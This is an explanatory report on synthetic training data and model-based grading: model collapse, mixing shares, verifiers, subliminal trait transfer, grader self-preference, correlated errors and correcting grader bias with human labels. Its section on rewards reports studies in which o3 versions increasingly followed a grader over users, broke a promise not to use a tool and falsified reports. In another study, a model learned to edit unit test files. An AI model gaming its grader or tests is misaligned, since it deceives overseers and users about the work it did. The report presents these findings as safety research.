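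Keeping the old data when adding generated data limits the damage but doesn't prevent all of it, and the generated data don't supply evidence that the old data lack. In a test with image models trained on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer had details such as glasses. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulation can't improve performance over successive rounds of training.

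### How much generated text is too much?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that sounds much worse. They show that even if only 1 percent of the training data are synthetic, adding more data of the same mix may stop helping. The reason resembles the formula for a gap that the imputer assumed. With a share p of synthetic data, the fitted relationship ends up p of the way from the true one to the synthetic one. Its squared error therefore can't fall below roughly

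p² × D,

where D is the squared error that would remain after training on unlimited synthetic data alone. More data reduce random noise but don't move this limit.

Because the share is squared, a small share matters less than it might seem. At 1 percent, the limit is one ten-thousandth of D. At 10 percent it is a hundredth, and at 40 percent about a sixth. The developer would notice the limit only once other errors were smaller than it. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although the trend can reverse for extremely large ones. Their proofs cover linear regression and a simplified version of neural networks, and they report that experiments with small language models and image models support the results.

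This is compatible with the result on accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from one round to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it can fall to zero. Both groups use "model collapse" for the failure they study. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, a loss of variety and the disappearance of rare cases.

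In one of their examples, an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the test described this as collapse because the error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since the error had stopped increasing.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most dramatic predictions depend on developers deleting all their earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic. Their criticism isn't independent, since Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper, but it seems right because developers have little reason to throw away a web crawl they already own. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare cases as a serious threat.

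Experiments from 2026 test mixtures closer to the ones developers use. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best collection of ordinary web text scored 13.8. Mixtures with rephrased text scored higher at every share of rephrased text tested, from 10 to 90 percent, with a peak of 16.8 at 60 to 80 percent.

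Rephrased text on its own did worse than an even mix with web text. The size of the loss depended on the format:

| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased only | Half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The web text mainly helped with everyday language and common sense. Part of the overall gain may come from generated text that resembles the tests. For example, training on tables with a question attached raised the score on a reading test by almost 19 points.

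At a larger scale, the best shares of synthetic text were lower. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes training on about a trillion tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters did best with about 12.5 percent synthetic text, and one with 6 billion with about 25 percent. The researchers tried only three shares for the larger model, and 25 percent was the highest, so its best share could be higher. They note that in distillation, where a model learns from another model's outputs, researchers typically find that training on synthetic data alone is more efficient.

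No single percentage is safe, and a cap copied from one project to another would be arbitrary. The results also make it hard to believe that generated data always hurt. Dohmatob and colleagues probably reach a different result because they test their models on the same kind of data as the real part of the training set, so synthetic data can only be equal or worse. But a developer doesn't want a model that imitates the average web page, so a clear tutorial based on a messy page may be closer to what the developer wants than the page itself.

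That suggests generating text only where the original is poor. *DataOrchestra* (2026) tests this with models of half a billion parameters. Two methods that rewrote everything did poorly on their own. Both beat raw text alone when their output was mixed with carefully selected raw text, but mixing it with randomly selected raw text was less reliable. DataOrchestra, which leaves good passages untouched and rewrites the rest, beat every mixture involving the other two methods.

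Statistics Canada's guidelines similarly call for keeping observed values in survey records unless there is a reason to replace them. If a record fails a consistency check, the software should change as few reported values as it can to make the record pass.

These mixing experiments tested a single round of generation. They don't show what share of model-generated text would be safe if each new model wrote the training text for the next. The web pages used as real data also include some unlabelled AI writing.

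### What a verifier adds

Retraining a model on generated data loses information because the process adds no new information. A verifier, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, can add some. If a model writes a program and the program passes a good set of tests, the test result gives the developer information that wasn't in the model's output.

Suppose a model solves 70 percent of a set of programming problems. The tests pass 95 percent of the correct solutions and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that pass,

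(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 96 percent

are correct. The next model can therefore train on better solutions than the first one usually writes. If the developer instead uses a model grader that shares the first model's misconceptions and passes 60 percent of the wrong solutions, only 79 percent of the accepted ones are correct.

Agencies use checks in a similar way. Banff searches for the closest donor whose values let the completed record satisfy rules such as revenue minus expenses equals profit. A record can satisfy that rule and still be wrong, just as a faulty program can pass weak tests.

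A verifier also can't add solutions that the model never produces. Suppose half of the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90 percent of the easy ones but only 5 percent of the hard ones. With a perfect verifier and one attempt per problem, hard problems make up about 5 percent of the accepted solutions. These solutions are all correct, but most of the hard problems are missing. To correct this, the developer could make 18 attempts at each hard problem for every attempt at an easy one, which would take much more compute, or ask people to solve some of the hard problems.

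Variety may matter more than correctness in pretraining text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared maths problems written by two small models, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, every Qwen output had both a problem and a solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution, so a strict filter on format would have favoured Qwen. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The researchers think Qwen's text was less useful because it was so uniform. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen outputs began with the same word.

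There is less general evidence on filtering than its popularity suggests. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues mentioned several proposals for selecting synthetic data, including one by their co-author Feng, but wrote that the proposals' effectiveness lacked rigorous study. *From Collapse to Improvement* still found no thorough evaluation in 2026. The case for a verifier seems strongest where its errors are rare and easy to measure, as with a proof checker. It is much weaker for essays, which have no equivalent of a test suite.

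### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can also change a model in ways that have nothing to do with their apparent content. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported this in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

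1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
3. A "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining numbers.
4. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait.
5. The researchers ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

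*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, student models trained on the output of a teacher model that preferred owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

The leading explanation is that the student picks up the trait because it starts from the same weights as the teacher. Giving the teacher a trait changes how it processes everything, so it also chooses slightly different numbers. When training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those numbers, it makes the student more like the teacher in general, including in its preference for owls. A hot deck has no comparable effect, because copying Dev's wage into Eli's record doesn't copy anything else about Dev.

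Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect but found that it varies widely. It was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most striking case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78 percent of its answers after training on the numbers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. For a few animals, including dogs and elephants, the preference weakened instead of strengthening.

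Another dispute is whether the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it does, and that the effect disappears with full fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later observed the effect under full fine-tuning, so LoRA isn't necessary, although it may well affect how strong the effect is.

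Tang and colleagues also tested how much the teacher and student must have in common. They used small Pythia models, which come in several versions that differ in their starting weights or in the order of their training data. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median increase in those cases.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
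|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur between models that don't share a base, but it is far stronger when they do. A developer can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by generating training data with an unrelated model. Many developers instead use their own earlier models, which may share a base with the new one.

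Filtering by content does little against this. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase ordinary sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software. They used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and they removed words associated with the teacher's favourite animal. Student models still became 19.1 points more likely to choose dolphins and 11.1 points more likely to choose eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were only 2 to 3 points, and the effect for owls wasn't statistically significant.

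They then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the paraphrases had noticeably softened the insult, which seems too few to explain the result.

Statistical screening may also miss the signal, and a screen that works for one model could easily fail for another. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia, however, Tang and colleagues found that the frequency of each number carried much of the preference. Sequences they generated with the same frequencies but no other pattern from the teacher retained 40 to 92 percent of the effect.

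Content filters are still useful for removing false or offensive text. But since they can't rule out a hidden trait, the developer also has to know where each item came from and examine the model that produced it. Gisler and colleagues suggest both precautions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to check the finished student model by looking for the trait in its weights. The method identified the right trait for nearly every student, but the researchers had planted those traits, so it may do less well with one that nobody expects.

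Statistics Canada's guidelines tell staff to record which donor supplied each imputed value. A similar record for generated text needs to include the model's name, its instructions, any fine-tuning and, where known, the base model, so that a developer can tell whether the teacher and student are related. In Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher told to love dolphins and the neutral teacher were both GPT-4.1 nano and differed only in their instructions, so a record listing just the model would have been identical for both.

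Suppose a developer discovers in December that a model it used in May to generate training data had been fine-tuned on bad data. If the developer recorded where each training example came from and which models trained on it, it can find every example the May model wrote and every later model trained on those examples. Without those records, it could search the text for signs of the problem and find nothing, even if the next model had already picked up the trait.

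## What goes wrong when one model grades another?

Developers often rely on a model grader when no verifier exists and there is too much text for people to read. The model's grade is in effect an imputed human judgement. The grader's errors matter most when they depend on which model wrote the answer.

### How a model grader works

The developer gives the grader a question, an answer and written instructions, and the grader returns a verdict. It may rate one answer on a scale, choose the better of two, or check an answer against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail requirements. Some graders also receive a correct answer for comparison, while others rely on what they learned in training.

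The order in which a model sees two answers can change which one it prefers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models choose the better of two summaries, then swapped the order and had them choose again. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25 percent of the time, and a small Llama 2 model did so 89 percent of the time. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

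In evaluation, the developer turns the grader's verdicts into a score, so an error misleads whoever reads the score. In training, each verdict becomes a reward. The model writes several answers, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, so an error in grading changes the model.

### How a grader creates a false gap

Suppose models A and B both answer 70 percent of questions correctly. The grader accepts 95 percent of correct answers from each. It also accepts 30 percent of wrong answers from A, which is related to the grader, but only 10 percent from B.

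| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from correct answers | 0.70 × 95 = 66.5 | 0.70 × 95 = 66.5 |
| Points from wrong answers | 0.30 × 30 = 9.0 | 0.30 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Score | 75.5 | 69.5 |

The two models are equally good, but A scores 6 points higher. As with the simulated survey respondents, a larger sample only makes the error look more certain. The gap's standard error is about 2 points with 1,000 questions and about 0.2 with 100,000. B would have to answer 77 percent of questions correctly to match A's score.

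The false gap equals the share of wrong answers times the difference in how often the grader accepts them, here 0.30 × 0.20, or 6 points. If both models were right 90 percent of the time, it would fall to 2 points. If the grader accepted 30 percent of wrong answers from every model, there would be no false gap, but any real gap would shrink by about a third, much as match bias shrinks the union wage gap.

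### Do graders favour their own answers?

The simplest reason for a grader to treat A and B differently is that it wrote A's answers. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. All three tended to favour their own, although the prompts didn't reveal who had written each summary.

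GPT-4 also distinguished its own summaries from the others 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew as their recognition improved. This suggested models favour their own work because they recognise it.

A good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a separate "gold" judgement of quality from the grader's score for its own answer. Even with this correction, a model that can't answer a question is probably also bad at grading answers to it, so it may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right.

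In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions on which the grader's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measured how strongly the grader voted for that answer. As a control, they swapped in another model's equally poor answer to the same question and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

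On average, the control removed 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had found. In a rerun of the summary experiment, GPT-4 supported its own weaker summaries less than it supported other models' weaker summaries. But some self-preference remained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62 percent of its vote on average and other models' wrong answers about 43 percent, a gap of 19 points.

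Raw comparisons still mislead for newer models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave their own and others' answers. GPT-5.5 and two other models scored their own significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a Qwen model scored theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

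Objective tests are less reassuring. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had graders read solutions to 177 programming problems and decide whether each would pass particular tests. They ran the tests to get the true answers. They then divided the rate at which a grader wrongly passed its own solutions by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If the grader in the A and B example had written A's answers, this ratio would be 3.

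| Grader | Share of verdicts correct | Ratio for its own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made few mistakes overall, which makes the denominator very small. Its few failed solutions may also have been unusually hard to judge. When the researchers compared only solutions of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three groups and to zero in the easiest group.

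They also tested graders on HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against rubrics that doctors can reasonably disagree about. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its treatment of other models would predict, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11 more. The Llama models showed no clear bias. These figures are less certain than those for code, because the "true" verdicts came from a majority vote of five other graders.

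Self-preference therefore seems much smaller than it did in the first tests, but large enough in some graders to change a ranking. It also varies so much between graders that one grader's figure is of little use for estimating another's.

### Errors that models share

Keeping a model from grading itself doesn't solve the problem if the grader makes the same mistakes as the models it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

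similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Take two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right 64 percent of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3 percent of the time, so chance agreement is about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.15 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.4. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

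Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The questions also exist in multiple-choice form, and the results on that version showed how accurate each model was. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent, so the grader had ranked the weaker model higher.

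The pattern extended beyond model families. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every grader gave higher scores to models more similar to it, with remaining correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. But a causal link is plausible, since a grader that shares a model's misconception would tend to accept answers based on it.

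In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. If this trend continues, a developer who picks the best available grader for a leading model will also tend to pick one that makes similar mistakes.

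### When the grader's relative wrote the training data

A model can also become related to a grader through its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of one small model, a "student", on each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers in pairs.

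The leakage score measures how far the win rate each grader gives its own student exceeds the average of the rates both graders give that student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student in 60 percent of comparisons with Gemini's student, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20 percent above average, the score for the pair is 20 percent.

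For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with Mistral 7B as the student and 27.9 percent with a larger Qwen model. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, which the researchers don't explain. It also depended on how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the data:

| Relationship between data writer and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One descends from the other | 19.3–22.3% |
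| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The graders could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so recognition can't be the main cause. Style seems to be part of the cause. In 82 percent of cases, a simple classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini in that test fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

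The score rose with the share of generated text in the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. This makes the vague public summaries of training data a problem for anyone who runs an evaluation. If a developer doesn't name the models that generated its synthetic data, outsiders can't tell which graders to avoid.

### Tests that models write as well as grade

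A model that writes test questions usually writes the answer key too. If nobody has checked the key, using it to grade answers is like testing an imputation method against a truth deck in which some of the "true" values are themselves imputed.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions and an answer key, and 60 of the key's answers are wrong. Models A and B each answer 700 questions correctly, but A is related to the model that wrote the test. On the 60 questions with a wrong key, A gives the key's wrong answer 36 times and the correct answer 12 times, while B gives the key's wrong answer 12 times and the correct answer 36 times. A therefore gains 36 marks for wrong answers and loses 12 for correct ones, so it scores 72.4 percent, while B scores 67.6 percent. A grader related to the model that wrote the test is unlikely to catch the errors in the key, because it probably makes many of the same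 mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The key generally inflated the scores of models that were less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because they lost a mark whenever they were right and the key was wrong. A perfect model's score would equal the key's accuracy, so this kind of test can't show that a new model is more accurate than the model that supplied the key.

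A developer could have a second model answer the questions, then drop every question where it disagrees with the key, but this would miss the mistakes that both models make. It would also remove questions where the key is right and the second model is wrong, which are likely to be among the hardest. A developer could instead have people check a random sample of the key, or use questions whose answers a program can verify.

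### When the grade is the reward

Training A on the grader's verdicts can change its wrong answers to suit the grader, which doesn't happen in an evaluation. Suppose A still gets only 70 percent of questions right but learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts 80 percent of the time instead of 30. Its score rises from 75.5 to 90.5, even though it answers no more questions correctly.

A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to observe, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what the model had learned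 about the grader.

Researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, OpenAI's automated code grader rewards single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. In the other, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy uses the quotation marks that the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified whom each model was trained to please.

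They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed much less. That makes it less likely that later versions simply followed all the documents more closely.

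The researchers also tested a conflict with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
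| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise almost every time. A developer who saw only that result might conclude the model was honest. In a second test, on falsifying reports, the late version again responded much more strongly than the early one to what it had learned about the grader.

This is good evidence of a change within that run, but it comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The versions also lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

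The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, so replacing a model grader with a verifier wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards for passing unit tests. This version had learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

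A grader's measured error rate therefore goes out of date as A is trained. If people check the grader before training and find that it accepts 30 percent of A's wrong answers, they have to check it again on answers that A writes after training. The final evaluation should also use a grader that supplied none of the rewards in training.

### Rubrics, outside graders and panels

Detailed rubrics help partly. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, graders favoured their own answers much more when choosing between two answers than when checking one against a rubric. But the bias persisted even for requirements as plain as "no commas", and on HealthBench it was stronger for topics such as communication than for accuracy. A rubric narrows what the grader has to decide, but it doesn't stop the grader from misreading a piece of code.

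Using a grader from another developer avoids direct self-preference and probably most preference leakage, but it does less to prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. Among six leading models, graders from different companies shared errors about as much as the three Gemini models did with each other.

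Panels combine several graders, usually by majority vote. Whether this works depends on how the graders' errors are related. In the example of A and B, suppose the developer adds two graders that each accept 10 percent of wrong answers from either model. If all three graders err independently, the majority accepts 6.4 percent of A's wrong answers and 2.8 percent of B's, so the false gap falls from 6 points to about 1. If the two new graders instead have the same blind spots as the first and always vote with it, the gap stays at 6 points, and the developer can cite a unanimous panel as support for it.

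Survey statisticians have a formula for this, because people in the same household or neighbourhood also tend to give similar answers. With n graders whose errors have an average correlation of r, the panel carries about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent graders. For the three leading models this gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or 1.4. However many graders the developer adds, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 1.8 if r stays at 0.56.

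Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. The panel was worth about 2.2 independent graders. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. If the models had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two similar data sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

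This result looks somewhat worse than it is, partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as errors are defensible. Also, a developer can identify the best member of a panel only by checking every member against people's judgments, so a panel may still be a sensible choice for someone who hasn't done that. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five model families reduced self-preference and was at least as accurate as its members, though some bias remained.

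Adding a different kind of grader can make a panel more independent without making it much more accurate. Hossain and colleagues combined their six leading models with five small open ones, which made different mistakes. This doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the accuracy of its majority vote only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent without the other models.

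Panels can also mislead if each vote is counted as a separate observation, though this mistake is easy to avoid. If ten graders each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. Across many samples of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79 percent of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52 percent when they counted each pair only once.

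### What counts as an independent source

Suppose an agency checked Eli's imputed wage by asking a second statistician to impute it with the same hot deck, rather than by comparing it with an independent source such as his tax record. The second statistician would also get $38, because the donor would again be Dev. The two statisticians' agreement would provide no new evidence about what Eli earns.

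A second model grader often resembles the second statistician more than the tax record. It is independent only if its errors are unrelated to the first grader's, which coming from a different company or having a high accuracy score doesn't guarantee. The developer can check this only by comparing both graders with something else, such as human ratings or a verifier. Research on grader bias has the same difficulty. Roytburg and colleagues treated other models' verdicts as the truth for subjective tasks, as Pombal and colleagues did for HealthBench, and both teams acknowledge that this is imperfect.

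Kim and colleagues recommend checking error rates against true answers for every combination of grader and model. One overall check isn't enough. In the A and B example, people who mark only A's answers would learn that the grader accepts 30 percent of A's mistakes, but not that it treats B's mistakes differently.

If people mark 100 answers from each model, about 30 from each will be wrong. The estimated difference in acceptance rates is then 20 points with a standard error of about 10, so the bias is barely detectable. With 400 answers from each, the standard error falls to 5 points. The developer could also use these marks to correct the two scores statistically.

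## How can a small human-labelled sample correct model labels?

A developer can have people label a random sample of the answers a model grader has scored, then measure the grader's average error and subtract it. Survey statisticians worked out this method in the 1970s, and machine learning researchers now use it under another name. The method removes the bias and gives a realistic margin of error, but it saves fewer human labels than developers might hope.

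### Error bars that are too small

An average that includes imputed wages can look as precise as one based only on reported wages, even though the missing wages are unknown. An expert panel warned NCES about this in the National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Accounting for Missing Data in Education Surveys* (1999). Analysts had often treated imputed values as reported, and when many values were missing, the resulting standard errors were much too small. The panel told NCES to use a method that accounts for the imputation, but didn't settle on a single one.

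The best-known remedy is multiple imputation, which earlier added 0.21 to the variance of the five workers' average wage. Its variance formula, Rubin's rule, is

T = W + (1 + 1/M) × B.

W (U in the earlier formula) is the sampling variance within a completed copy, averaged over the M copies, and B is the variance of the estimates between copies. The formula adds B/M because an average over only a few copies is itself slightly random.

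He and Zhang (2023), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Complex Survey Data using SAS®*, apply the rule to a US health agency's web survey. They deleted about a fifth of the incomes, which the survey records in 16 brackets, and imputed them five times. In a simplified calculation that ignores the survey's clustered design, W was 0.003021 and B was 0.001115, so

T = 0.003021 + 1.2 × 0.001115 = 0.00436.

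The standard error is the square root of T, or 0.066. Someone who ignored B would report 0.055, which is 17 percent too small.

Bartlett and Hughes (2020), in *Bootstrap inference for multiple imputation under uncongeniality and misspecification*, show that the rule can make T too small or too large if the imputation model is wrong or incompatible with the analysis. They recommend drawing many random samples from the incomplete records, imputing the missing values in each sample separately, and measuring how much the results vary between samples.

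### Why running the grader again doesn't help

A developer might try to use Rubin's rule by running a grader several times and treating each run as an imputation. Suppose model A is right 70 percent of the time, but five grader runs on the same 10,000 answers give it scores of 75.3, 75.4, 75.5, 75.6 and 75.7, for an average of 75.5. In squared percentage points, W is 0.185 and B is 0.025, so T is 0.215 and the standard error is 0.46. The usual 95 percent margin of 1.96 standard errors gives a range of 75.5 plus or minus 0.9, which is far from the true score of 70.

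B measures only what changes between runs. The grader accepts about 30 percent of A's wrong answers in every run, so all five scores contain this error and B doesn't include it. In multiple imputation, the draws come from a model fitted to observed values and reflect uncertainty about that model, whereas rerunning a grader involves no such fitting and doesn't reflect uncertainty about the grader.

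*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that rerunning an unchanged set of tests usually moved the result by at most one case. This is good evidence that the grader is stable, but a grader that always makes the same mistakes is just as stable. Rewording the prompt or adding other graders would raise the between-imputation variance B somewhat, but B would still not reflect errors shared by all the prompts and graders. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation systems either treat the grader's output as the truth or rely on such fixes.

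### The difference estimator

To find the grader's systematic error, the developer needs observed values. Suppose people grade another 500 randomly chosen answers from A, and the grader scores the same 500. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the corrected score is

grader's average on the 10,000 + average of (human grade − grader's grade) on the 500.

Assume that the 500 answers match A's long-run rates exactly:

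| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 66.5% | 3.5% |
| People fail | 9.0% | 21.0% |

People pass 70 percent and the grader passes 75.5 percent, an average gap of −5.5 points, so the corrected score is 75.5 − 5.5, or 70 percent.

A bad grader makes the corrected score less precise but doesn't bias it, because the formula adds and subtracts the grader's expected average, leaving only the human average. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes the same argument for opinion surveys, where a model predicts the answers of people nobody interviewed.

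The margin of error comes from both the gap, measured on 500 answers, and the grades on 10,000. The gap is 1 or −1 for 12.5 percent of answers and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.125 − 0.055², or 0.122. The variance of the grades is 0.755 × 0.245, or 0.185, and that of the human labels is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

| Data | 95 percent margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 grades only | 1.96 × √(0.185 ÷ 10,000) | 75.5 ± 0.8 |
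| 500 human labels only | 1.96 × √(0.21 ÷ 500) | 70.0 ± 4.0 |
| Both | 1.96 × √(0.122 ÷ 500 + 0.185 ÷ 10,000) | 70.0 ± 3.2 |

The first result has a small margin of error, but it is wrong. Of the other two, using the human labels alone gives a variance of 0.00042, and adding the grader reduces it to 0.00026. That is a ratio of 1.6, so 500 human labels with the grader give the same precision as 800 without it. Grading more answers would add very little, because the 500 human labels are now the main source of error. With a million grades, the margin would still be 3.1 points. To reduce it to 1 point, the developer would need about 4,700 human labels with the grader, or 8,100 without it.

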